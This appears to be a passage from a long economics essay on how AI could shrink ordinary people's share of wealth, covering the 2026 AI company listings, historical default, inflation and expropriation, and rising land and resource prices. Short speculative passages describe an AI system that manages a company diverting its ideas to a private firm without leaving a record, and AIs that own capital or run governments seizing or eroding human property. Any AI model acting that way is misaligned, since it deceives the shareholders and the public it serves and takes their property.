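Her share falls in every row, but she becomes poorer only in the last, where displacement is faster than growth.

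*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) examines a sudden version of that case. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote an outline and a set of tests, and AI agents then wrote nearly all of the paper. Each year in the model, there is a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden leap in AI productivity. In the baseline case, a singularity raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household's consumption falls by 25% (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75). In a more severe case, total consumption rises tenfold but the household's share falls to a twentieth of what it was, so its consumption halves.

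In the model, the household cannot buy private AI equity, such as founders' stakes and shares in companies that have not yet listed, so it cannot insure itself fully. It can buy listed AI stocks, whose dividends more than triple in the baseline singularity, but other investors want the same protection, which raises the price of these stocks. If the chance of a singularity is 1% a year, with no risk of human extinction, AI stocks cost 26.5 times their yearly dividends, compared with 13.3 times for other stocks.

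The 25% loss is an assumption of the model, so it is not evidence of what AI would do. The household loses mainly because AI replaces its wages. The equations set the dividends of all listed companies equal to total consumption, so those dividends rise by 50% too, and a retiree who lived entirely off an index fund would be 50% richer after the baseline singularity. The model leaves out the arrival of new companies, which causes the displacement in *Drifting apart*. It is therefore a better guide to the risks for workers with few shares than for people who already live off a fund.

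In the preface, Chen points out some of the agents' mistakes. One proposition, about when households would prefer to block AI development, is wrong as written because it includes the risk of extinction. That error does not affect the consumption figures.

The paper also considers a government that taxes AI owners at 30%, wastes 27% of the money and transfers the rest to the household. In the severe case, the household then consumes 3.5 times as much as before the singularity, instead of half as much. In the baseline case, the same tax leaves it slightly better off than before. A fast-growing economy could therefore afford to compensate people even through a government this wasteful, if the government chose to.

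### When the founders are machines

Private companies' share of American corporate capital has already risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% by about the end of 2025, according to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel. The figures come from Federal Reserve data on closely held shares and exclude financial companies.

Trammell and Patel attribute the rise mainly to companies whose value lies in technology and ideas. Outsiders find such companies hard to assess, and publishing the details could help competitors. Large investors can examine a company privately, so they will pay more for its shares than the public will. As wealth becomes more concentrated, companies also have less reason to list. The poorest half of American households own only about 1% of the listed shares that households hold, so a company raising money gains little by reaching them.

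Trammell and Patel suggest that AI could reverse this trend by making unusual companies easier to value and small savings cheaper to pool. They add that governments could tax private companies more heavily, make it easier to go public, or let banks invest deposits more freely. They doubt that the gap between the returns of the rich and the poor would close completely.

Human founders have at least kept the same families from owning everything. A founder with little money can become richer than people who inherited their wealth, partly because founders and early staff keep much of the gain from a new company. But Trammell and Patel argue that this would end once entrepreneurs were machines that people owned and passed on to their children. In Kogan and colleagues' terms, the inventor's fraction η would go to the inventor's owner.

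Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had earlier described a simpler model with a similar result. In his model, whoever controls resources this year controls what those resources produce next year. If everyone invests everything, someone with 1% of the world's resources keeps 1% indefinitely. If some people spend more than others, the most patient investors gradually end up with nearly everything. Christiano thought the model did not fit the past, because the most important resource had been people, and nobody can control the next generation. Machines, land and ideas can belong to whoever produced them, so he thought AI might make the model much more accurate.

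Christiano's model and *Drifting apart*, by Gârleanu and colleagues, differ on where new companies come from. In Christiano's model, every new company grows out of something that somebody already owns, so no outsider displaces existing owners. In *Drifting apart*, new companies start outside investors' portfolios, and investors have to buy shares in them.

Machine founders would end the displacement of index-fund investors only if listed companies owned the machines. Suppose private companies hold 19% of corporate capital and listed companies 81%, and private capital grows five percentage points a year faster. After 20 years, private companies hold 39%. Listed companies' share has fallen by a quarter, from 81% to 61%, without any new founders, because the same private owners have kept earning higher returns. This would be worse for social mobility than displacement by human founders, because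 no outsiders would get rich.

Jan Kulveit objected in a comment on the essay that AI systems would probably come to own the capital themselves. The founders would then be AI systems that nobody owns. Displacement would continue, much as in Millidge's argument about small leaks, and the rich families in Trammell and Patel's essay would lose their share too.

### The listings of 2026

Trammell and Patel gave xAI as an example of a company that ordinary savers could not buy directly through a retirement account. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, which raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its November IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Index-fund investors can now own parts of both companies.

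Passive investors missed most of the growth so far because it came before the companies listed. Anthropic was already worth $965 billion when it filed for a listing around the start of June (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*). By the time it listed, it was worth $1.5 trillion. Amazon, by comparison, was worth less than half a billion dollars when it listed in 1997, so public investors could share in nearly all its growth. Some index-fund investors did own a little of Anthropic indirectly through Google and Amazon, which had bought stakes in it.

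The public could also buy only a small part of the company. Anthropic offered 980 million shares (Hürriyet Daily News, *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*), or about 5% of the company at the offer price. Up to 20% of the offering was for small investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). Even if they received the full 20%, they got only about 1% of Anthropic.

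People who missed the offering and bought when trading opened paid 34% more than the offer price of $83, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). At about $111 a share, $1,000 bought about nine shares instead of twelve.

Index publishers disagree about how soon funds should buy such companies. Nasdaq changed its rules so that SpaceX could join the Nasdaq-100 after 15 days, Quartz (2026) reported. S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) kept stricter rules for the S&P 500, an index tracked by about $7.5 trillion of index-fund money. A newly listed company must trade for 12 months, make at least 10% of its shares available to the public, and earn a profit in the latest quarter and in total over the latest four quarters. Anthropic therefore cannot join before November 2027. SpaceX planned to sell less than 5% of its shares, according to Axios' *Surprise!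 S&P will not change its rules to get SpaceX in early* (2026). Analysts quoted in Bloomberg's *SpaceX and Other Mega IPOs May Wait Years to Join the S&P 500* (2026) did not expect it to earn a yearly profit until 2027.

The same publisher did relax the rules for its total-market indexes. Since 8 June 2026, a very large company can qualify even if the public can buy less than 10% of its shares. Those shares must be worth at least a tenth of the total value of the hundredth-largest company in the index. A new listing that meets this and the other requirements can join with five business days' notice. Anthropic's $81 billion offering would easily meet the size requirement.

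An investor in a total-market fund will therefore own part of such companies much sooner than an investor in an S&P 500 fund. But these indexes weight companies by the value of their publicly available shares, not by their total value. A fund that owned 10% of the publicly available shares in every company would own only about 0.5% of Anthropic. As founders and early investors become free to sell, the fund would buy more shares at the market price at that time.

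Adding new companies to an index sooner could also cost investors money, since Sammon and Shim's results suggest that funds do better when they adjust their holdings less often. But if an index waits a long time, its investors miss the growth of any company that does well in its first year. The S&P 500's rules give investors some protection against overpriced new companies, at the risk of more displacement.

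The new rules also do nothing about companies that have not listed. OpenAI has postponed its listing to the first half of 2027 and is trying to raise money privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). The listings of 2026 give passive investors a larger share of those companies' future growth, but most of the growth that made the companies so valuable had already gone to other owners. When the companies join the main indexes, the data will appear to show a burst of displacement at that time, much as it did when coverage widened in 1972, even though the companies' displacement of older ones happened years earlier.

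### Competition or expropriation

Most displacement is ordinary competition. A shareholder owns part of particular companies, which gives her no right to the profits of companies that other people build. If customers prefer a new company's products, nobody has taken anything that belonged to her. She may also have paid less for her shares because other investors expected this to happen. A law protecting her from displacement would have to protect old companies from better ones, at customers' expense.

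The case is less clear when the law keeps a passive investor from buying in. American securities rules have long restricted most private share offerings to people who earn more than $200,000 a year or have more than $1 million in wealth, not counting their home. The rules protect people from fraud and from losing savings they cannot spare, but they also keep most savers out of companies that may later displace the ones they own. Removing the rules would help only a little, since the most successful private companies can choose their investors and seldom need small sums.

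Displacement comes closest to expropriation when insiders use an old company's resources to build a new one for themselves. In 1931 Charles Guth, president of the American sweet-shop chain Loft, acquired a large stake in the bankrupt Pepsi-Cola business. He built up the business with Loft's money, staff and factories. In 1939 Delaware's Supreme Court ordered him to hand his Pepsi shares to Loft, because the opportunity had belonged to the company. Loft's shareholders had kept all their shares, but without the ruling Guth would have kept most of the value their company had helped create.

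An AI system that managed a listed company could do something similar if it also worked for a private company with the same founders. It might notice a profitable idea in the listed company's data and develop it in the private one. Shareholders could rely on the rule that defeated Guth, unless the company had waived it in advance, as Delaware has allowed since 2000. They would also have to find out where the idea came from, and an AI system that had learned from both companies' data might leave no record of this.

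## When rulers erode claims and when they seize them

An insider such as Charles Guth has to take other people's property quietly, because a court may order him to give it back. A government makes the law and commands the police, so it can seize property openly. Russia's new rulers did so in 1917 and 1918, whereas American and British governments after 1945 took a great deal of value from savers without seizing their bonds or deposits. Whether AI-run governments or companies would confiscate human property depends partly on why these governments chose different methods.

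### How often governments default openly at home

A government that owes its citizens money can refuse to pay them, or it can let inflation shrink what the payments buy. In *The Forgotten History of Domestic Debt*, Reinhart and Rogoff (2008) compiled records for 64 countries and found 68 open defaults on domestic debt and 250 on foreign debt since 1800. Some governments stopped paying altogether. Others imposed worse terms, as Greece did in 1932 when it cut the interest on its domestic debt by 75%.

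Governments usually defaulted openly on domestic debt during an economic disaster. On average, output fell by 4% and prices rose by 170% in the year of a domestic default, compared with 1.2% and 33% in the year of a foreign one. Most governments that defaulted at home were therefore also inflating away savings.

Erce, Mallucci and Picarelli (2024), in *Sovereign defaults at home and abroad*, found a similar pattern in 115 restructurings of domestic debt and 182 of foreign debt between 1980 and 2019. Hyperinflation often accompanied default, especially on foreign debt, and did not replace default at home. Governments thus seem to choose between erosion and seizure mainly when they have time to wait, and may use both when they are desperate.

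A default can also leave a lender's legal claim largely intact. Erce and colleagues found that governments seldom reduced the face value of their debt and more often gave themselves longer to pay or lowered the interest. Suppose a saver's $1,000 bond falls due today, and the government replaces it with a ten-year bond for the same amount that pays 3% a year. If lenders would demand 10% for such a loan, the new bond is worth about $570, so the saver has lost 43% even though the government still owes her $1,000.

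### Losses that the counts miss

Lists of this kind understate erosion far more than they understate open default. Reinhart and Rogoff call their total of 68 domestic defaults a lower bound, because such defaults leave few traces. They note that hardly anyone outside Argentina has heard of its large default in 1989. They leave out financial repression altogether and count inflation only when it exceeds 20% a year.

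Their list includes the United States for 1933, when Congress cancelled the gold clause, although bondholders' money kept its buying power. The losses after 1945 did savers much more harm, but the list leaves them out because inflation stayed below 20%.

India's losses in the 1970s count as an inflation crisis. Banks there lent to one another at 6.6% in 1973 and 13.5% in 1974, while prices rose by 21.2% and 26.6%. Money earning those interest rates lost about 21% of its buying power in two years. A loss of 2% a year for twelve years would have reduced its buying power by about as much, but would not have appeared in the data as a crisis.

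In a typical year between 1800 and 1939, about 20% of countries were in default on foreign debt, while about 12% had either defaulted at home or had inflation above 20%. Even with so high a threshold for inflation, losses at home became more common after the Second World War. Reinhart and Rogoff argue that this happened because governments had adopted money with no link to gold, which made inflation the easier way to take from savers.

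Foreign companies have more reason than small savers to publicise their losses. *Covert Confiscation* (Esberg and Perlman, 2021) combined three datasets to count 628 expropriations of foreign investors in 89 developing countries between 1960 and 2006. Each entry covers all the firms a government took in one industry in one year, so an entry can represent one mine or a whole banking system. About 54.5% were overt, meaning the government formally nationalised the firms.

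The other 45.5% were covert. A government might force an owner to sell cheaply, rewrite a contract under threat, or let police or private groups take over a business. In Côte d'Ivoire in 2003, 25 policemen occupied the offices of an American telephone company, and the government then said it deplored the incident.

Overt and covert expropriation both peaked in the 1970s, declined over the next two decades and rose again after 2000. Owners in the covert cases still lost their assets or contracts, so these cases are closer to seizure than to erosion. Esberg and Perlman deliberately left out regulations that merely made an investment less valuable, and they also left out limits on moving money abroad. According to *Even Constrained Governments Take* (Graham, Johnston and Kingsley, 2018), such limits have replaced expropriation as the most common and most costly way to violate foreign investors'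 property rights. So nationalisation declined after the 1970s partly because governments changed methods.

### How much seizure has to destroy

A ruler who can use either method has to consider how much value seizure would destroy. Suppose people hold claims worth $100 billion, and the ruler can erode them by 3% a year. The ruler values $1 next year as much as $0.97 now, a discount factor of 0.97. Erosion brings in $3 billion in the first year. In the second year it brings in 3% of the remaining $97 billion, which is worth $2.82 billion today, and each later year is worth about 6% less than the one before. This is a yearly version of the earlier formula for a taker's gain:

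**value of erosion, as a share of the claims = e ÷ (1 − β × (1 − e))**

Here e is the fraction taken each year and β is the discount factor. Erosion is worth about 51% of the claims' value, so seizure yields more unless it destroys 49% or more of that value. This loss includes damage to the ruler's other interests, such as lost investment, higher borrowing costs and fighting. The table shows what erosion is worth at other rates.

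| Yearly loss | Discount factor 0.90 | Discount factor 0.97 | Discount factor 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 25% | 50% |
| 3% | 24% | 51% | 76% |
| 6% | 39% | 68% | 86% |

A ruler with a 10% chance of losing power each year, and no other reason to prefer money now, would use a discount factor of 0.90. That ruler would gain more from seizing claims than from eroding them by 3% a year, unless seizure destroyed more than about 76% of their value. A secure ruler with a discount factor of 0.99 would prefer erosion if seizure destroyed more than about 24%.

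These figures assume that nobody adds to the claims. If savers keep replacing what they lose, the ruler can collect $3 billion every year, and at a discount factor of 0.97 erosion is worth the full $100 billion. Seizure would then be a mistake if it cost anything and stopped people from saving. But if savers spend 3% of what they have left each year, erosion is worth only about $34 billion. People who are still saving are therefore safer from seizure than people living off their savings, though they are a better target for erosion.

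### Whether the ruler will need to borrow again

A government that wants to borrow next year has to care what lenders expect. Chari, Dovis and Kehoe (2020), in *On the Optimality of Financial Repression*, show that if such a government cannot commit itself to repay, its best policy can be repression, meaning that it makes banks hold more government debt than they would choose to hold. This leaves the banks with less to lend to businesses. A government that could commit itself to repay would never use repression, because a simple tax on banks would raise the same money with less harm.

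Default is tempting once a government has borrowed, because it raises money from savings that already exist, so people cannot avoid the loss by working or investing less. Suppose a government owes $100 billion and would lose $60 billion in future borrowing and trust if it defaulted. If households hold all the debt, default leaves the government $40 billion better off. Lenders who foresee this refuse to lend that much. Default is less tempting if it would also damage the banks.

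Now suppose the government makes banks hold half the debt. Default would destroy $50 billion of the banks' capital, and if the economy loses a dollar for each dollar of capital destroyed, the total cost of default rises to $110 billion. The government could default and then rescue the banks, but that would cost $60 billion and save only the $50 billion it owed to households. Both options cost more than they save, so the government repays the debt, and lenders can safely lend it the full $100 billion.

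In this model, repression protects lenders by giving the government more to lose if it defaults. Its benefits outweigh its harms only when a government needs to borrow an exceptional amount, as in a war, and the government should relax it as the debt falls. This roughly fits the American record, in which banks' share of federal debt was very large just after the Second World War and fell over the following decades.

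But Chari and colleagues assume a government that wants to maximise households' welfare. It would rather not use repression, and uses it only because nobody would otherwise lend it enough. Reinhart and Sbrancia describe governments that used similar rules to pay savers less than they would have earned in an open market. Both accounts can be true of the same policy. An American bondholder in 1946 may have been safer from default because banks held so much of the debt, but she still lost money every year.

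Rulers have also treated lenders differently depending on how much they expected to need them. In 1813 Denmark cut its domestic debt by 39% but kept paying foreigners. For decades the Soviet Union pressed its workers to buy state bonds. In April 1957 it repudiated about 253 billion rubles of domestic debt, as Reinhart and Sbrancia record, and announced an end to the compulsory sales. It no longer wanted the workers' loans, so it had little to lose by not repaying them.

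### How soon the money has to arrive

Rulers can start eroding claims quickly, but they gain from it slowly. Jeanne (2025), in *From Fiscal Deadlock to Financial Repression*, points out that central banks and bank regulators can impose repression without a vote, while legislators may argue about taxes for years. In Jeanne's model, a deadlocked government first places more of its debt with banks at near-market rates. It forces rates down only if the debt keeps growing.

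Jeanne's data on advanced economies suggest that the first stage begins when government debt reaches 100–120% of GDP, since banks and central banks have bought nearly all the debt above that level. Every G7 country except Germany may have entered this stage. But none has started forcing rates down, not even Japan, whose debt exceeds 200% of GDP. Governments therefore have a long time to agree on taxes before they resort to the harsher kind of repression.

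A government fighting for survival cannot wait that long. The Bolsheviks repudiated Russia's debts and confiscated gold, and then foreign currency, within a year of taking power. They were fighting a civil war and did not expect to borrow again from the people whose wealth they were taking.

Governments that follow legal procedures have found it hard to take wealth so quickly. They usually come closest with a capital levy, a one-off tax on what people own. France introduced one in 1945, with rates of up to 20% on wealth and up to 100% on wartime gains. Brassac (2026), in *Taxing Wealth & Enrichment*, estimates that taxpayers owed about 12% of national income. Most paid between 1946 and 1948, while prices rose by about 50% a year, so the state received only about 3.2% of national income. Inflation had reduced the real value of the tax owed, much as it does with money that savers lend to the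 state.

West Germany's levy of 1952 was much larger, at about 60% of national income, and lost far less of its value to inflation. Its main part took half of people's assessed wealth, but they could spread the payments over about thirty years. That came to less than 2% of the assessed wealth a year before interest, so most owners could keep their property and pay out of income. Although the government announced the full amount, owners felt the levy much as they would have felt slow erosion.

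A levy does the least harm to saving if people believe it will happen only once, because they cannot undo past saving. But a government that has imposed one levy can impose another. The Economics Observatory notes that the Netherlands used two after the Second World War, and that Finland and Italy each repeated the policy within a few years. A ruler who erodes savings has less of this problem, because the ruler has not promised savers that the loss will stop.

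### Who can resist

In a democracy, property owners fight and delay a capital levy, which gives them time to move money abroad. For this reason, *The Capital Levy in Theory and Practice* (Eichengreen, 1989) concluded that levies succeed only in cases like Japan after the Second World War, where an occupying power imposed the tax. The IMF's *Once And For All* (2013) drew largely on that survey when it warned that levies have almost never raised much money.

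Brassac objects that Eichengreen ignored nearly all the other levies of that period. A careful review from 1959 found that those levies had worked better than anyone had reason to expect. West Germany's levy supports the objection, since a democracy imposed it and collected large sums. France's levy supports it less because it raised so little.

Several levies fell on small or powerless groups. Japan's levy applied only to the richest 2–3% of families. Czechoslovakia's, after the First World War, targeted a small German minority. Brassac also mentions levies on Jews in Nazi Germany in 1938 and on non-Muslim minorities in Turkey in 1942. These groups could do little to stop the tax, and most other citizens had no reason to fear having to pay it too.

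Political limits on a government seem to affect how it takes property more than whether it does. Esberg and Perlman found that governments answerable to legislatures and voters were less likely than others to nationalise foreign investors' firms, but nearly as likely to expropriate them covertly. In 2012, for instance, Kyrgyzstan's parliament blocked the nationalisation of a Canadian company's gold mine but let a commission seek a new contract that would favour the government.

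Graham and colleagues similarly found that checks on a government's power reduced outright expropriation but hardly affected limits on moving money. Countries with strong legislatures also differ in many other ways, so neither study proves that the legislatures caused the difference. But the findings fit the post-war record, in which democracies with independent courts eroded savings for decades.

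Autocrats may also prefer to look lawful, so erosion need not be limited to governments that face elections. The American Economic Association's *The economics of autocratic legalism* (2023) describes research by Dan Cao and Roger Lagunoff, who think this preference may help explain how wealth has changed hands in Russia and China.

Owners who vote can at least insist on payment when the state takes their property. When Britain nationalised its railways in 1948, shareholders received government-guaranteed stock that paid 3% a year and was due for repayment by 1988. Prices rose nearly fourteenfold over those forty years, so £100 of principal bought about what £7 had bought in 1948. Shareholders had avoided seizure without compensation, but those who kept the stock lost most of its real value to inflation.

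### The same choice in an AI-run economy

AI companies need human savings now, but people without wages would be living off what they already had and would have little new money to invest. In the example, this change reduces the value of erosion from 100% of people's claims to about 34%. AI-run companies that paid for their own growth would also not need investors. Both changes make seizure more attractive.

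Seizure might also disrupt production less in an AI-run economy. Hajzler's *Expropriation of Foreign Direct Investments* found that governments were especially likely to take foreign firms in mining and petroleum. One likely reason is that an oil well keeps producing after its owners leave, whereas officials may be unable to run a more complicated business. AI systems that already ran such a business would not have this problem.

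But people might by then own only a small part of the economy, and a ruler would also care about the rest. Suppose people own 1% of all wealth, and a ruler with a discount factor of 0.97 could erode their holdings by 3% a year. Compared with erosion, seizure would gain the ruler at most another 49% of that 1%. A 0.5% fall in the value of everything else would cancel this gain. If people owned 20% of all wealth, it would take a fall of about 12%.

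Human property might therefore be most at risk of seizure while people still own a great deal but the economy no longer needs their savings. Later, when people own less, even a slight fear among AIs that their own property would be taken next might make seizure not worthwhile, unless they felt sure that only human owners were at risk.

If people could still vote, they could probably prevent open confiscation, but the post-war record suggests that they might tolerate losing 2% or 3% a year. A government or an AI system trying to take their wealth would therefore have good reason to prefer erosion. If people lost the vote, they would be much like the foreign companies in Esberg and Perlman's data, except that no foreign government would protest on their behalf.

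AIs that owned the same assets as people would also have something to lose. If AI-run banks held a lot of government debt, a default would damage them too, as it does banks in Chari and colleagues' model. But the government in that model can default on households and compensate the banks, and Erce and colleagues found that real governments usually default on some debts and spare others. The Russian state collects its own Sberbank dividends in cash while it freezes those of Western shareholders. Owning the same assets as AIs would protect people only if the government could not treat the two groups differently.

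Inflation cannot make that distinction, but AIs could escape it by moving their savings out of deposits and bonds first.

### If governments lose their wage taxes

A government may also erode savings because it is short of money. Growiec and colleagues expect labour's share of income to fall steeply if AI can do all essential work. In 2024 the United States government got about 84% of its revenue from individual income and payroll taxes, mostly on wages.

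Suppose wages are 60% of national income and are taxed at 25%, raising 15% of national income. If capital owners received all national income instead, a 15% tax on capital income would replace the lost revenue. Growiec and colleagues list other options, including taxes on computing power, land, energy and consumption. A government would have to turn to savers only if owners blocked such taxes or moved their computing power abroad. Jeanne's model describes the first case, in which political deadlock leads to financial repression.

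Inflation could not fill a gap of that size for long. If the government owed savers 100% of national income at fixed interest rates, inflation would have to reduce the debt's real value by 15% a year. Unless people kept lending, the debt's real value and the government's yearly gain from eroding it would both halve in just over four years.

Governments could save more by holding interest rates down in a fast-growing economy than they did after 1945, when they saved about 1–5% of national income a year. Suppose lenders could earn 10% above inflation elsewhere, but the government paid them only enough to match inflation. On a debt equal to national income, the government would save 10% of national income a year, or two-thirds of the lost wage taxes.

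But only lenders with no alternative would accept such terms. AIs would rather buy computing power, so the government would have to rely on pension funds and people's bank deposits. If these held half its debt and other lenders received the full market rate, the government would save 5% of national income. It would probably be most tempted to underpay lenders early in the transition, if wages fell before faster growth brought in other revenue.

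### Erosion that nobody chooses

The comparison with seizure applies only when someone deliberately takes value, so it doesn't cover inflation that central banks cause by mistake, or displacement.

It is often hard to tell whether officials intend savers to lose money. If prices rise by 5% a year while banks pay 2% on deposits, officials may be helping the treasury, or they may have expected inflation to fall. Their later decisions are better evidence than their first one. If they keep a ceiling on interest rates after years of inflation, or stop savers from moving money abroad, they have chosen to let savers lose money, even if they did not originally plan to.

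The distinction also affects what can protect owners. Voters can demand an end to an interest ceiling, and a ruler may abandon a policy that frightens lenders. Neither kind of pressure would stop displacement, because nobody is weighing its benefits against its drawbacks.

Losses that nobody chose can also make it easier to take property deliberately later. British landowners may be an example, since they faced heavy inheritance taxes only after industry had strengthened other classes.

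## Whether a shrinking share can still buy what people need

A smaller share of the economy need not make anyone poor. World output is now about $14,000 a person. If the economy grew a thousandfold and people's share of its income fell to 1%, their average income would be about $140,000. Thousandfold growth would take about 26 years at 30% a year.

Fast growth could also raise the return on savings. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) calculate in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that lenders might earn 31% a year above inflation in an economy growing by 30%. A saver with $50,000 would then earn $15,500 a year, compared with $1,000 at a rate of 2%. Returns like these are why Millidge thinks almost everyone might live far better than today.

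People without savings have no share to draw on. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, according to Trammell and Patel. For people who do have savings, a shrinking share can still buy what they need only if the prices of those things don't rise faster than their wealth.

### How AI demand could make necessities expensive

Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI systems might outbid people for the land, energy and raw materials needed for data centres, power plants and factories. If an AI-run company could earn more from a field than a farmer could, it would pay more for the field, and food would become more expensive. A family could then struggle to pay the rent even if excellent medical advice and endless virtual worlds cost almost nothing.

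Kulveit and colleagues also suggest that producers might stop making resource-intensive goods for people. A fall in people's share of spending would not cause this by itself. If people spent ten times as much on food as they do today, farming would be a bigger business than it is now, even if AI systems spent a thousand times more on other things. Farms would close only if AI demand pushed the cost of their land, power or machinery above what people could pay.

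People have been outbid for food in a growing economy before. Between two and three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943. The economist Amartya Sen argued that the rice supply was only slightly below normal, and that wartime spending had raised prices faster than rural labourers' wages, so they could no longer afford food. Some historians think the shortage was worse than Sen believed. The victims had few assets, so the famine is a closer precedent for people who lose their wages than for people with growing investments.

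Even a growing investment can fall behind when supply is fixed. At current prices,

**fraction of all land an owner could buy = her share of total wealth ÷ land's share of total wealth**

If land stays at the same share of total wealth, an owner whose share of that wealth halves can buy half as much land, no matter how much more she can buy of other things.

Suppose her wealth grows by 10% a year and land prices by 12%, both measured in AI-made goods. After 30 years she can buy 17 times as many AI-made goods but 42% less land. If land is a constant share of total wealth, her share of the total falls by about 2% a year, close to the rate at which new companies have diluted American shareholders. The table shows the results for other growth rates.

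| Yearly growth of her wealth | AI-made goods she can buy after 30 years | Land she can buy after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | the same | 97% less |
| 5% | 4.3 times as much | 86% less |
| 10% | 17 times as much | 42% less |
| 15% | 66 times as much | 2.2 times as much |

In the 10% case, someone who could afford twice as much land as she needed would run short after about 38 years, and someone who could afford ten times as much would run short after about 128 years. Both figures assume that she spends none of her wealth.

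She could protect herself now by buying the land she needs. Homeowners have already done this for housing, so rising land prices threaten tenants most.

### Why a price index could miss it

Suppose that, in the same example, the money price of AI-made goods falls 2% each year, so the price of land rises by about 9.8%. After 30 years, AI-made goods cost about half as much and land costs 16 times as much. If the average household always spends 18% of its budget on land and 82% on AI-made goods, a price index that follows its spending stays flat. The owner has 9.5 times as much money, so official statistics would show her real wealth rising by the same factor, although she can buy 42% less land.

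The index stays flat because it assumes that people use less land as the price rises. An index that kept pricing the original purchases would more than triple. A family already living in one room cannot cut back much further, so the second index better reflects its cost of living.

National indexes also usually weight each household by its spending, so they reflect rich households more than poor ones. If a poor pensioner spends 60% of her budget on things whose price follows land, her cost of living quadruples while the national index stays flat. A pension tied to that index would not rise, so it would buy her only about a quarter of what it did before. Indexed bonds would lose purchasing power for her in the same way, even if statisticians calculated the index honestly.

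### How expensive resources could become

Natural resources now earn only about 5% of world income. Trammell and Patel note that this is much less than in the distant past and shows few signs of rising. At that level, people who together received 1% of world income could in principle rent a fifth of the world's natural resources. If resources came to earn half of all income, the same 1% would rent only 2% of them.

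Trammell and Patel expect the resource share to approach 100% eventually if solar panels and robot factories fill the world, but they think it may stay low for a long time. In that case, the danger Kulveit and colleagues describe would come late, perhaps after people's share of income had already become very small.

Bare survival takes few resources. Eight billion people eat about one terawatt of food energy, while about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth. If crops turned 1% of the sunlight they received into food, feeding everyone would take about 0.06% of the total. If people together had 1% of world income, they could probably afford this even if all income went to the owners of resources, but with 0.01% they could not. These figures are averages, so the poorest people would go hungry well before the combined share fell that low.

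### Interest rates and the price of existing assets

How well savers keep up with land prices depends on the return they can earn. The calculation by Chow and colleagues uses a standard formula:

**real interest rate = ρ + g ÷ σ**

Here g is the growth of consumption per person, ρ is people's impatience, and σ is the intertemporal elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people postpone spending when interest rates rise. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% gives a real interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, so borrowers must offer higher rates. Fear of human extinction also raises interest rates, because people save less for a future they may not live to see.

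A rise like this would help people with money in short-term deposits if banks had to compete for it, but banknotes would still earn nothing. A government could keep the gain for itself by capping interest rates, as governments could after 1945.

Holders of old bonds would do badly. If a $1,000 inflation-indexed bond pays 2% for another 20 years and the market rate jumps from 2% to 31%, the bond's price falls to about $69. An owner who keeps it still receives every payment with its purchasing power intact, at least as measured by the index, but she cannot lend the money at the new rate until the bond matures.

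Share prices could rise or fall, because faster growth raises both future profits and the interest rate that investors use to value them. In a simple model where dividends grow as fast as the economy,

**share price ÷ yearly dividend = 1 ÷ (real interest rate − growth)**

If σ is 0.5 and ρ is 1%, a rise in growth from 2% to 30% cuts the price of a share from 33 times its dividend to about 3 times, a fall of 90%. If σ is 1, the price does not change, and if σ is above 1, it rises. (The paper's text reverses this condition, but its formula and numerical example match the version here.) Economists disagree about the value of σ. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow and colleagues cite the economist John Cochrane's argument that in practice faster growth lowers share prices.

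A retiree who lives on dividends doesn't need to worry much about such a fall. Her dividends would be the same the next day and would then grow by 30% a year, less whatever new companies took. The share price would recover in about nine years, but a retiree who pays her bills by selling shares could run out of them before then.

Houses are harder to value. Chow and colleagues think land and commodity prices could soar if AI can replace labour but not land or raw materials, though higher interest rates would push prices down. Suppose a site earns $20,000 a year in rent, growing by 1% a year. If investors want a return of 5%, the site is worth $500,000. If rent growth rises to 12% but investors want 31%, it is worth only about $105,000. The homeowner can still live there, but she may no longer be able to pay for a care home by selling it.

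AI may add little to the value of cheap houses. The poorest half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, but Trammell and Patel point out that most of a typical house's value comes from the building or from being near other people. The price of a median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. A homeowner could therefore have much of her wealth in property but very little of it in land.

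### Evidence from bond markets

Investors don't seem to expect interest rates of 31%. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined yields on US government bonds around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mainly around releases that led forecasters to expect general AI sooner.

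Investors may have become less hopeful about growth, or less worried about extinction. But yields can also fall while expected growth rises. If AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets, everyone else may expect to consume less in future and want to save more in safe bonds. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11%, the safe interest rate falls to near zero, and the extra return on shares rises from 6% to over 20%.

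An earlier model by the same economist gives the opposite result. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), households that are richer when the technology arrives control more of the AI labour. Before it arrives, households compete to accumulate wealth, which pushes one-year interest rates to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without that competition.

The kind of growth matters too. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. Chow and colleagues accept that if AI keeps producing new goods that people badly want, an extra dollar could stay valuable however rich people become. People would then have no reason to save less, and interest rates need not rise.

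How a cautious saver fares depends heavily on which of these models is right. If safe interest rates rose with growth, her deposit might keep up with land prices. If they stayed near zero, even without a government ceiling, her deposit would buy 97% less land after 30 years (the first row of the land table), while shareholders might keep up easily.

### Electricity and land near data centres

Data centres already compete with households for electricity. *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026) estimates that they had raised American wholesale electricity prices by 6.9% by 2025, and by 15% in northern Virginia, and projects that the national effect will reach 12.3% by 2028. About half of the extra money paid to generators went to plants whose costs were already below the market price, so some of what households lost went to the owners of power companies.

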